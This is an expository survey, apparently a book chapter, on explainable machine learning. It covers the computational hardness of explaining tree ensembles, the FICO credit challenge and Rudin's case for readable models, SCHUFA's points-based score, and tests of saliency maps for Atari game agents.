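Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, though finding one may take very long. For example, anyone can check a proposed contrastive explanation by changing the features and running the forest again. #P contains the corresponding problems of counting how many solutions exist. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Researchers generally assume that P is not equal to NP, which means that no such method exists.

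In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) compared the computational complexity of five explanation tasks on a single model and on an ensemble. They proved some of the results and took others from earlier work. The results for trees are below. "P" also marks calculations that take polynomial time.

| Task | One tree | Ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | P | coNP-complete |
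| Find a smallest contrastive explanation | P | NP-complete |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Count the inputs that keep the decision | P | #P-complete |
| Compute Shapley values | P | #P-hard |

In coNP, the counterpart of NP, a single counterexample quickly proves that a proposed reason fails, but there may be no short proof that it holds. Σ₂ᴾ is a level above both because the program has to find a small set of features and also rule out every counterexample to it. The counting task measures how close a set of features is to being sufficient. For the three-tree lender, fixing only the high income leaves four possible inputs, three of which are still approved.

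The Shapley result is consistent with TreeSHAP's speed. TreeSHAP explains a total score that splits into one part per tree, while the hard problem is explaining the yes-or-no result of the trees' vote, which doesn't split in the same way.

Izza and Marques-Silva's proof that forests are hard to explain shows how voting creates the difficulty. Suppose a lender has n rules, each a list of conditions, and approves anyone who satisfies at least one. The corresponding forest has one tree per rule, which votes yes exactly when that rule holds, and n − 1 trees that always vote yes. If any rule holds, at least n of the 2n − 1 trees vote yes, which is a majority. With three rules, two of the five trees always vote yes, so one more yes vote is enough for approval. A forest can therefore represent any such list of rules, and deciding whether a list covers every possible case is coNP-complete.

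That problem remains hard even when every rule has only three conditions, so the trees in the construction need only three tests each. Bassan and colleagues prove more generally that all five tasks remain hard when the base models are limited in size, whether those models are trees, linear models or neural networks. They conclude that the difficulty comes from combining the models. Boosting often uses shallow trees, but keeping the trees shallow does not by itself make the ensemble easier to explain.

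### Two linear models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and votes yes if the total reaches a threshold. A points table for loan applications is one example. A program can easily find a smallest sufficient reason for one linear model, but the problem can be intractable for an ensemble of just two.

Suppose two models each add up the weights of whichever of four features are present, and the weights are 7, 11, 18 and 26. One model votes yes when the total is above 44, the other votes yes when it is below 44, and a tie counts as yes. The ensemble then answers no only when the total is exactly 44, such as 18 + 26 or 7 + 11 + 26. Confirming that such an ensemble always answers yes requires showing that no selection of the weights adds up to the target. Deciding whether any selection does is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, and Bassan and colleagues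 build their proof on it. Checking a sufficient reason or finding a smallest contrastive explanation is already hard with two models. Their proof that finding a smallest sufficient reason is at the higher Σ₂ᴾ level uses five models.

The result is less of a concern for an ordinary points table. When the weights are small whole numbers, a program can keep a list of the possible totals, so the hard cases need weights with many digits.

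### Few trees and many trees

A sufficient reason is easier to check when the ensemble has few trees. Every input ends in one leaf of each tree, and those leaves determine the vote. A program can therefore go through every way of picking one leaf per tree, discard combinations whose conditions contradict one another or the feature values fixed by the reason, and compute the vote for the rest. If no remaining combination changes the decision, the reason is sufficient.

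With k trees of m leaves each, there are mᵏ combinations of one leaf per tree. Examining each one takes little time, so the total time is roughly proportional to mᵏ. Three trees with 8 leaves each have 8³ = 512 combinations, which a computer can easily check. But 100 such trees have 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to check.

Bassan and colleagues show that four of the five tasks take polynomial time for any fixed number of trees. The exception is finding a smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-complete even for one tree. A program can still find a reason that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, though a shorter one may exist.

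Even a better method would probably have the number of trees in the exponent of its running time. A counterexample to a proposed reason is a set of k leaves, one from each tree, that are all compatible with one another. Finding one resembles the clique problem, which is to find k points in a network that are all directly connected. Researchers believe that the exponent for that problem has to grow with k. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) connects the two problems by turning a network into an ensemble that accepts a certain kind of input exactly when the network contains k such points.

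Bassan and colleagues therefore advise people who want explanations to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. Three trees with 64 leaves each and 24 trees with 8 leaves each both have 192 leaves, but the three trees have 262,144 combinations of one leaf per tree, while the 24 trees have about 5 × 10²¹. Using fewer trees may make the forest less accurate, because a forest reduces error by averaging over many different trees.

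Neural networks show no such gap between one model and an ensemble. A programmer can place the networks side by side and add layers that compute the vote, which gives a single network about the same size as the ensemble. Any explanation task for the ensemble is then a task for one network, so it can't belong to a harder class. However, all five tasks are already hard for a single network. Merging decision trees can produce a much larger model, because one tree that reproduces the vote of k trees may need a separate leaf for each compatible combination of their leaves.

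### How solvers perform on real forests

The hardness results rule out a method that is fast on every forest, but the forests people train may be much easier to explain than the ones in the proofs. As an extreme example, a forest of 100 identical trees is as easy to explain as one tree.

Izza and Marques-Silva used a SAT solver to analyze random forests trained on real data. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and either finds yes-or-no values that make it true or proves that none exist. They wrote each path through a tree as a rule, such as "if the arteries are blocked and there is chest pain, tree 1 votes yes", and added conditions that count the votes and require a different decision. If the solver proves that no input with the chosen feature values satisfies the formula, those values are a sufficient reason for the forest's original decision.

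To shorten a reason, the program starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), it can free income, because the payment record and job still guarantee approval. If it then frees the payment record, the solver finds the counterexample (0, 0, 1), so the payment record has to stay fixed. Freeing the job instead also allows a counterexample, so the job stays fixed too. The resulting reason is no missed payments and a steady job, though a different order could have produced a different pair. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of features, while finding a shortest reason requires a harder kind of optimization.

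The forests were trained on 32 public data sets and had 100 trees, each three to eight tests deep. Finding one reason took less than a second on average for all but three of the data sets. On a data set with 64 features and ten classes, the formula had 36,708 variables, and a reason took 2.8 seconds on average and 14.6 at most. The solver was also faster than Anchor, a method that searches for approximate reasons by sampling inputs, on 8,438 of 8,746 decisions. This is good evidence that exact reasons can be found quickly for forests of moderate size, but it doesn't show whether the same is true for a forest of 500 trees that are each ten tests deep.

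Audemard and colleagues avoid the hard check by looking for feature values that guarantee the votes of a majority of individual trees. A program can test each tree separately, so the work grows only in proportion to the size of the forest and the number of features. The resulting reason is still certain to be true, but it can be longer than necessary. In their example of a three-tree forest that identifies orchids, two features are sufficient, but every reason of the new kind has three. In their experiments, however, these reasons were on average slightly shorter than the sufficient reasons the solver found, which is possible because neither method was looking for the shortest reason.

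Boosted trees need a different formula because each tree outputs a number to add to a total instead of a vote. Ignatiev and colleagues used a solver that handles these numeric weights on XGBoost models with 50 trees per class, each at most four tests deep. In November 2026, they reported results for 3,755 predictions on 21 data sets. Every search for a single explanation finished within the five-minute limit. Finding a sufficient reason took 1.5 seconds on average, with a median of 0.27, and finding a contrastive explanation took 0.8 seconds.

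Their main advance is a new kind of explanation that gives advice a refused applicant might want. A contrastive explanation guarantees only that some change to the listed features would reverse the decision if everything else stayed the same. The new kind also specifies the new values and lists which other features have to stay as they are. For example, suppose the three-tree lender refuses an applicant who has a high income but a missed payment and a new job. A clean payment record would lead to approval as long as the income stays high, whether or not the job becomes steady. Finding such an explanation took 2.1 seconds on average, and it typically required changing only one feature. However, counting features ignores the size of each change, so doubling an income counts the same as raising it by a tenth.

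Listing every closest alternative takes much more computation. That search timed out on 428 of the 3,755 predictions, and one completed search produced 17,697 alternatives.

Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, convert a forest in advance into a logical circuit from which a program can list all the reasons for any decision. They tested forests of 9 to 100 trees on 19 data sets. Conversion took between half a second and 53 minutes per class on average, and listing the reasons for a decision then usually took well under a second. The most difficult case was a forest of only 16 trees with 34 features, where listing the sufficient reasons took 77 seconds per decision. On every data set, changing fewer than two features was enough on average to flip a decision.

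### Whether people can use an exact reason

Bassan and colleagues call a model interpretable if a program can compute its explanations efficiently, which they distinguish from human understanding. By their measure, a single tree is easier to interpret than a forest, even if the tree has 10,000 leaves and is too large for anyone to understand. The solver experiments measured time, length and number of reasons, but did not test whether people understood the reasons or made better decisions with them.

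Sufficient reasons can be too long to be practical. Those for the XGBoost models contained nine features on average, more than twice the four that US lending rules suggest as a practical limit. A reason can also be narrower than necessary because it uses exact values. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces these with ranges that still guarantee the decision, so an income of 41,250 might become any income above 30,000.

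Choosing among many true reasons may be harder. Ji and Darwiche found an average of 761 sufficient reasons per decision for the 16-tree forest, and *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) treats choosing which one to show as a challenge for the field. One response is to score each feature by the share of reasons that contain it. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), every feature scores two thirds. The scores are a fair summary, but the applicant can no longer see from them that any two features would have been enough.

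The method may produce some reasons only because it considers people who could not exist. For example, everyone with a mortgage owns a home, but a solver that isn't given this fact also checks the decision for mortgage holders who don't own one. It may then keep a feature in the reason just to exclude them. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that ignoring such constraints can greatly increase the number of redundant reasons.

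The guarantee also covers only the decision. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that, for boosted trees, changing the other features can't change the predicted class but may still change the model's confidence. For example, changing those features could alter a loan applicant's estimated chance of default without affecting approval, which matters if the lender uses that estimate to set the interest rate.

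Reasons can be shorter if they don't have to hold for every input. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) describes reasons that hold for a large share of inputs and can be arbitrarily smaller than the shortest exact reason. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), high income alone is such a reason, because three of the four possible inputs with high income are approved. It is half as long as an exact reason, but it fails for a high earner with a missed payment and a new job, whom the lender would refuse.

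## The FICO challenge: one readable model in place of an ensemble

Feature attributions and exact reasons both start from an opaque model. A lender could instead use a model that people can read, provided it predicts about as well. In 2018, a public competition on credit data tested whether such a model was possible.

### The data and the task

In April 2018, FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score, announced the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with several university partners (FICO, 2018). Entrants received anonymized records of about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a home equity line of credit, which lets people borrow against their home's value. Each record had 23 features from credit bureau files, such as the average age of the person's accounts. Entrants had to predict whether each person would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.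 About half did, because the data came from a group already considered risky.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument against explaining opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) wrote that the organizers of the FICO challenge told entrants to build a black box (an opaque model) and explain it afterwards. Her team submitted a readable model instead, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018). That paper gives a milder account of the guidelines, in which they asked for explanations of the whole model and of single predictions but did not necessarily ask for a readable model.

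### How the Duke model computes a risk

The model sorts the 23 features into ten groups of one to four related features. Each feature earns points according to the range its value falls in. One group contains a single feature, a rating that summarizes other signs of risk:

| External risk rating | Points |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | 1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | 1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | 0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
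| 81 or more | −1.094 |

These points are running totals. Everyone with a rating starts at −1.094. A rating below 81 adds 0.768, one below 76 adds another 0.595, and so on. Training keeps each of these steps from being negative, which enforces monotonicity.

The model adds up the points within a group and converts the total, plus a constant, into a chance of default. For an applicant with a rating below 64, this group alone gives 81.9 percent. A second layer then combines the ten groups:

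risk = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

Here r₁ to r₁₀ are the chances from the ten groups, α₁ to α₁₀ are weights that cannot be negative, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the total into a probability, as it does for boosted trees. Anyone with the tables and a calculator can reproduce the result.

The model explains each prediction by listing the two largest factors from each of the two groups that add most to the total. For one sample applicant, the model estimated a 95.2 percent risk, mainly because of late payments and a short credit history. Two of the four factors were an average account age of 48 months or less and one of 69 months or less, so the list contained only three distinct reasons.

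A readable model can still leave questions about why an applicant was refused. Ranking the groups by αr compares each one with a zero chance of default, which no applicant has. Using an average applicant as the baseline could change the ranking. The external risk rating is a score computed elsewhere, so an applicant refused mainly for a low rating would still not know what had lowered it.

### Accuracy and judging

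In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) split the records into ten parts and tested each model on each part after training it on the other nine. They gave the competing models either the original features or the same ranges the readable model uses.

| Model | Accuracy, original features | Accuracy, ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's readable model | – | 73.8% |
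| XGBoost | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Single decision tree | 70.2% | 71.2% |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |

On the ranges, the readable model is 0.6 percentage points more accurate than XGBoost. Accuracy varied by about two points from one part of the data to another, so this difference is too small to show which model is better. The larger gap on the original features is weak evidence against XGBoost. Trees choose their own cut-off points, so XGBoost's gain of more than two points when given those of the ranges suggests that it was not well tuned.

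The Duke team won a special recognition award, but IBM won first place. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes IBM's entry as even simpler, with two rules of three conditions each. It was 72 percent accurate, while the best model of any kind reached about 74 percent. A lender using IBM's model instead of the best one would make about 20 more wrong predictions per thousand applicants. The two rules also sort people into only two groups, which is little help in setting interest rates.

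For the main prize, the judges asked data scientists with knowledge of the field to study each entry's explanations and predict the model's output without seeing it. According to Arya and colleagues, the data scientists' accuracy counted for 70 percent of the score and their speed for 30 percent.

This test penalizes explanations that mislead people about what the model will do, but not those that misdescribe how the model works while still predicting its outputs well. It also favors very short models. FICO did not publish the scores, so outsiders can't tell by how much the readable entries beat the post-hoc explanations. The test involved no loan applicants.

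### The argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation is either unnecessary or unreliable. If it matched the model on every input, it could replace the model. If it matches the model only 90 percent of the time, for example, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and a refused applicant can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

Rudin's example of an unfaithful explanation is about COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, ProPublica's model could predict the scores well without showing how COMPAS calculates them.

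Complicated models also cause practical problems that an explanation does not fix. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If staff mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of the forms contain at least one error. The score also ignores how serious the current charge is. Judges have to account for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out. A list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offenses was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, and a judge could see at once what it left out.

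The strongest form of the argument is about who should have to justify the choice of model. An opaque model with an explanation gives people two models to check, and either may be wrong. If a readable model is equally accurate, a lender or court gains nothing by taking that risk. Rudin therefore proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally good readable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, expressing doubt that a black box is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision.

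The choice between unnecessary and unreliable leaves out explanations that are true but partial. A sufficient reason for a forest's decision, for example, is correct for everyone it covers but can't replace the forest. Chen and colleagues object that a lender may cite too many accounts as its reason for refusing one person, yet approve another with just as many. This is a fair criticism of many attributions, but it doesn't apply to sufficient reasons, because everyone who meets one gets the same decision. Sufficient reasons can still be long, numerous and slow to compute. A lender might accept these drawbacks for a more accurate model, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that readable models are just as accurate.

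### Why a readable model is likely to exist

Rudin's explanation for the close results is that a limited set of data can't single out one best model. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

R(ε) = { f : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε }

The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. On the FICO data, with a margin of one percentage point and all models using the ranges, the set includes Duke's model, logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network.

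Rudin argues that if many models with different predictions are almost equally accurate, some of them are probably close to a simple function, which would then be nearly as accurate as the best model. The predictions have to differ, because a thousand near-copies of one 500-tree forest would include no readable model. Rudin presents this as a reason to expect readable models in many fields, not as a proof, and warns that finding them can take a lot of computation.

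The FICO result is a good reason to look for a readable model that can replace an ensemble, but the only way to find out whether one will work for a particular data set is to try. The FICO data were favorable because every feature already had a clear meaning, and someone could probably have sorted the features into sensible groups after half an hour with the data description. Raw images and text don't come with features like these.

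Duke's model is wrong about 26 percent of the time and IBM's about 28 percent, so they could disagree on anywhere from 2 to 54 percent of applicants, depending on how much their errors overlap. A refused applicant can see how a readable model reached its decision, but not why the lender chose that model over an equally accurate one that would have approved them.

### Where opaque models keep a lead

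In slides for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Rudin stated that most methods, including very simple models, are equally accurate on tabular data. Current benchmarks don't support that as a general rule. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a continually updated comparison of models, now covering 51 tabular data sets. Boosted trees still perform well, and neural networks match them when given more computing time and combined into ensembles. The best results come from ensembles that mix different kinds of model, which are even harder to read than a forest.

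Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance for use on many different tables, perform best on smaller data sets. Such a model takes a lender's past records and a new application as input and makes a prediction without further training. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) includes seven of them in its comparison, including the recent TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2. Tabular foundation models add a new difficulty for explanation because every past record in the input can affect the decision about a new applicant.

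Even a lead of one percentage point can matter, since over 100,000 applications it amounts to 1,000 decisions. But TabArena compares models on fixed data, so it can't measure what Rudin contends is the main benefit of a readable model, that it helps people improve the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1 percent of one another on any fixed version of the data. Because the team could read the results, it found errors and false assumptions, and correcting them improved accuracy significantly. A lender also can't use TabArena to learn how large the gap would be on its own records, so the weaker of Rudin's two proposals seems more practical.

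### Compressing a forest into one tree

A lender that already has an accurate forest could try to turn it into a single tree. In 1996, Breiman and Shang used an ensemble to generate training data for a new "born again" tree, which only approximated the ensemble. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) shows how to find the smallest tree that gives the same answer as the forest on every possible input.

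Their method collects all the cut-off points in the forest and uses them to divide the inputs into cells. Within a cell, every tree gives a constant answer, so the vote is constant too. The program then works out the smallest depth D needed for each block of cells:

D(block) = 0 if the vote is the same throughout the block; otherwise the minimum, over all possible cuts, of 1 + max[D(left part), D(right part)]

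It stores each answer for reuse and skips cuts that can't improve the result.

The lender's forest of an income tree, a payment tree and a job tree has one cut-off per feature, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. The born-again tree tests income first and the payment record second, and tests the job only if those two disagree. It has six leaves, the same number as the three original trees together. Any decision is easy to follow, although the rule "at least two of three" still doesn't appear anywhere in the tree.

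Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. They tried the method on forests of ten trees, each at most three tests deep. The table gives the average number of leaves for three of their six data sets.

| Data set | Forest | Smallest identical tree | Shallowest identical tree | Shallowest tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
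| FICO | 47 | 39 | 71 | 16 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 460 | 79 |
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 2,279 | 36 |

The breast cancer forest could fit on a few pages, but the smallest single tree with identical outputs has several hundred leaves. Finding that tree took 23 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second for the FICO data. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version, which produces a tree with the same outputs but not always the smallest one, handled a data set with 50 features in under a minute.

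Most of the extra leaves cover combinations of values that never occur in the training data. Pruning removes any test that has no training examples on one side. This makes the trees much smaller. Accuracy fell from 95.3 to 94.6 percent on the breast cancer data and stayed the same on the FICO data. But the pruned tree can now disagree with the forest about an applicant unlike anyone in the training data.

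Compression also can't make a forest more accurate. The FICO forest was right 69.7 percent of the time, and so was its 16-leaf tree. Duke's model and IBM's two rules were both more accurate, although the tests used somewhat different versions of the data. A lender starting from scratch with these data would have done better to train a readable model directly.

### SCHUFA's new score

Lenders keep opaque models for commercial reasons as well as for accuracy. Chen and colleagues doubted that FICO would want to publish a fully readable model even if one existed, because a secret formula is worth money. FICO does publish the weights of five broad categories in its score, such as 35 percent for payment history. In 2021, Chen and colleagues noted that Equifax and Wells Fargo had developed explainable credit models but kept them proprietary.

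The German credit bureau SCHUFA has gone further with a new score that adds up points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999. SCHUFA shows consumers the same score that companies see. BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score* gives March 17, 2026 as the score's start date. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, almost the entire adult population.

People can look up how the points work for each criterion. The one for recent inquiries about current accounts and credit cards, for example, is worth up to 117 points. SCHUFA gives all 117 to someone with no inquiries or new accounts of this kind in the past year, and 0 to someone with three or more. Several within 28 days count as one. According to PwC Legal, the aim is to let consumers understand and, in principle, reproduce their own score.

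According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about 25 percent of the companies that used its older industry scores have adopted the new score, including eight of its 100 largest customers. SCHUFA expected about half of all customers to have switched by the end of 2026. The transition runs until the end of 2028, partly because banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval. SCHUFA still lists boosted trees alongside logistic regression among its current scoring methods.

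Publishing the points has not satisfied everyone. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from the federation of German consumer organizations (vzbv), collects complaints from March to May 2026. The federation selected striking cases, so they don't show how common the problems are. Some people's ratings had fallen when the new system arrived, although their finances had not changed, and SCHUFA sent only general replies to their questions. One man with more than 300,000 euros in available funds and no debts objected to his score of 695.

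Several complaints were about the criteria. People asked why they should lose points for moving house or switching to a cheaper bank. The age of a person's oldest credit card is also a criterion, and a 22-year-old complained to a consumer center about losing points for things that come with being young. SCHUFA says that age itself is not a criterion, according to Biallo (2026), a consumer finance guide. A points table lets people check the addition and see which criteria lowered their scores, but they would need repayment data to check whether those criteria predict missed payments.

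The score is also only part of a lending decision. SCHUFA notes that banks use various data in their credit checks, including its score. If a bank fed a fully readable score into its own boosted trees, the applicant would understand that one input but not the decision.

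## Atari players and the heat maps used to explain their moves

A network that plays a video game usually receives only pixels, which mean nothing individually, unlike the inputs to a credit model, such as income or missed payments. Researchers have therefore often explained these networks with saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect the output. Much of this work uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Researchers can alter these games, for instance by moving an enemy or freezing the score, to check whether an explanation is true.

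### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, measured how much a patch of the screen matters by blurring it and running the network again. Their network has two outputs. One gives each possible action a raw score, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. The other estimates the return. If I is the current frame, the altered frame is

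I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M gives each pixel a weight that is highest at the center of the patch and falls with distance. The altered frame is blurry around that point and sharp everywhere else. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, makes its position less certain. A gray square would hide the ball too, but it would also add edges and a color that could affect the network.

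The saliency of the patch is

S = ½ Σ [ z(a) − z′(a) ]²

where z(a) is the score of action a on the original frame, z′(a) is its score on the altered one, and the sum runs over all actions. Suppose a Pong agent's scores for up, stay and down are 2, 1 and 0. If blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 1, the ball's saliency is ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If blurring an empty corner only changes the last score to 0.2, the corner's saliency is 0.02. The researchers centered a patch on every fifth pixel of an 80 × 80 frame in each direction, which takes 256 altered frames, and enlarged the results into a heat map. They made a second map in the same way for the estimate of the return.

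The formula discards some information about how the scores changed. Scores of 3, 1 and −1 after blurring would also give a saliency of 1, although the agent would be more certain about going up rather than undecided. Scores of 4, 3 and 2 would give a saliency of 6 and a very bright spot, although the probabilities of the three actions would not change, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Raw scores nevertheless made sharper maps than probabilities did. The method also blurs only the current frame. These agents had a memory of earlier frames, so the ball could matter to an action and still be dark on the map.

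### What the maps appeared to show

Greydanus and colleagues made heat maps for agents that played Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders better than people do. The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the game is predictable, and had overfit to this one opponent.

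In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of aliens, the maps highlighted individual aliens before the agent shot at them, which looked like aiming. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around above it. The map for the return began highlighting the tunnel's location between one frame and the next, and kept highlighting it until the tunnel was finished. The researchers described this as a "tunneling mode".

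In one experiment, researchers knew in advance what the heat maps should highlight. They added pixels at the top of the screen that showed which move an expert agent would make, and trained new agents to imitate the expert. Control agents got random pixels instead. Nobody could tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the heat maps for the agents trained with hints highlighted the hint pixels. The researchers also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout. Eleven students said the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 18 said so after seeing the maps.

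The experiment shows that a map can expose a cue that researchers planted. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out that they verified the maps only in this case. For aiming and tunneling, they had no known answer to compare the maps with.

### Turning stories into tests

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed how researchers were using saliency maps. They found 46 claims about Atari agents in 11 of the 90 papers they examined. All 46 relied on the assumption that the agent was focusing on the bright areas, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behavior. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims would be hard to test, such as one that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

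They proposed stating claims in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behavior. For example, if the agent has learned to recognize tunnels and aim at them, the heat map should highlight a tunnel wherever it is. They tested such predictions with Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games that lets researchers set the state of the game directly. Moving the bricks in Toybox creates a screen that could appear in the ordinary game, unlike blurring, which creates one that the game would never show.

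They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and made three kinds of map from the same altered states. Perturbation maps use the blur described above. Object maps show how much the Q-values change when a whole object is covered with the background color. Jacobian maps use calculus to show how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output.

In Breakout, the researchers moved the wall and its tunnel sideways. In the heat map, the tunnel was brighter after a move to the right and dimmer after a move to the left, and moving the ball and paddle to match did not restore the original pattern. The agent had therefore not learned to aim at tunnels in general. It may still have learned to aim at a tunnel where its own play usually opened one.

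In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the heat maps as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep its place on a memorized route. The researchers reset the score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or counted it down from 3,000. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the score's brightness over time stayed close to the original pattern. For all three kinds of map, the change in brightness was only weakly correlated with the change in reward, with no coefficient above 0.29. The maps correctly highlighted the score as something that mattered to the agent, but they looked much the same whether a change lowered the reward a little or a lot.

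Researchers tested the impression that enemies in Amidar were brighter on the heat maps when close to the player, which would suggest that the agent was responding to the risk of collision. Over 1,000 frames, the object maps showed no consistent relationship between brightness and distance. The perturbation maps showed a weak one in the expected direction, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, but moving the enemies closer or farther away had no consistent effect on their brightness.

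Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent but can't confirm them. They tested only two games and one type of agent, and based their three hypotheses on watching their own agents play, so their results don't show how many of the 46 published claims were wrong. But hardly anyone had tested those claims, and all three hypotheses had seemed reasonable until the researchers tested them by changing the game.

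Later work has done more to develop the maps than to validate them. *Explain Your Move* (2019) used the same blur in a new method, which it also applied to chess and Go, and *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compared four ways of disturbing the image. Some researchers measure the maps instead of interpreting them by eye. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which, as the agents improved, their maps became more like records of where human players look. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* still treats validation as an open problem and proposes testing explanation methods on a simulated Atari console whose workings are fully known.

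### The opponent's paddle in Pong

A map that matches where a person would look can still be misleading. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) that agents can play Pong by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The built-in opponent moves its paddle toward the ball's height with a small delay, and the two heights had a 99.6 percent correlation over 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

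They discovered this with an agent whose decisions people can read. It turns the screen into a list of objects, computes relations such as distances, and chooses its move with a decision tree. The tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already reported a sign of the problem. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball played no better than random against a person, or against an opponent that tracked the ball only part of the time.

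To find out whether ordinary deep networks used the same shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible while it went on playing. Agents that had easily won the original game dropped to the level of random play. Their saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which had looked like a sensible basis for playing. The unfamiliar screen alone could have confused the networks. In a second altered game, the screen looks normal, but the opponent stands still after returning the ball, so its paddle no longer reveals the ball's height. Performance dropped in this version too.

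The maps may have correctly marked which areas affected the output, but they can't show what information the network takes from an area. The opponent's paddle could matter as an obstacle to shoot past or as a clue to the ball's height, and it would be bright on the map in both cases.

The readable agent was easy to correct. The researchers removed the opponent from its list of objects and trained it without the shortcut, and it could then play both the original game and the version with the invisible paddle. It averaged 17.5 in the original game, compared with 17.2 for the agent that could see the opponent, so losing the shortcut did not lower its score.

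### Making the games easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test to 17 games. HackAtari, their collection of more than 224 variations, alters the games by overwriting values in the console's memory. Most variations are meant to be no harder for people than the originals. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. Another moves the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels, which people often don't notice.

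Every type of agent did significantly worse overall on the altered games. Performance fell the least, by about 20 percent, for readable agents like those that exposed the Pong shortcut, and a deep network design called IMPALA still scored above human level on average. The researchers also had 128 people practice a game for 10 to 15 minutes, then play the original and one variation for 15 minutes each. People adapted far better than the agents, each of which had learned a single game from scratch.

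Blüml and colleagues interpret the lower scores as evidence that agents rely on shortcuts. This is convincing for Pong, where a readable tree had already pointed to a specific cue. But an agent might do worse after a color change or a shift of a few pixels simply because its network can't handle small visual changes. An altered game can show that an agent depends on something it shouldn't need, but identifying it takes more specific tests.

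### Explaining the action, the return and the prediction

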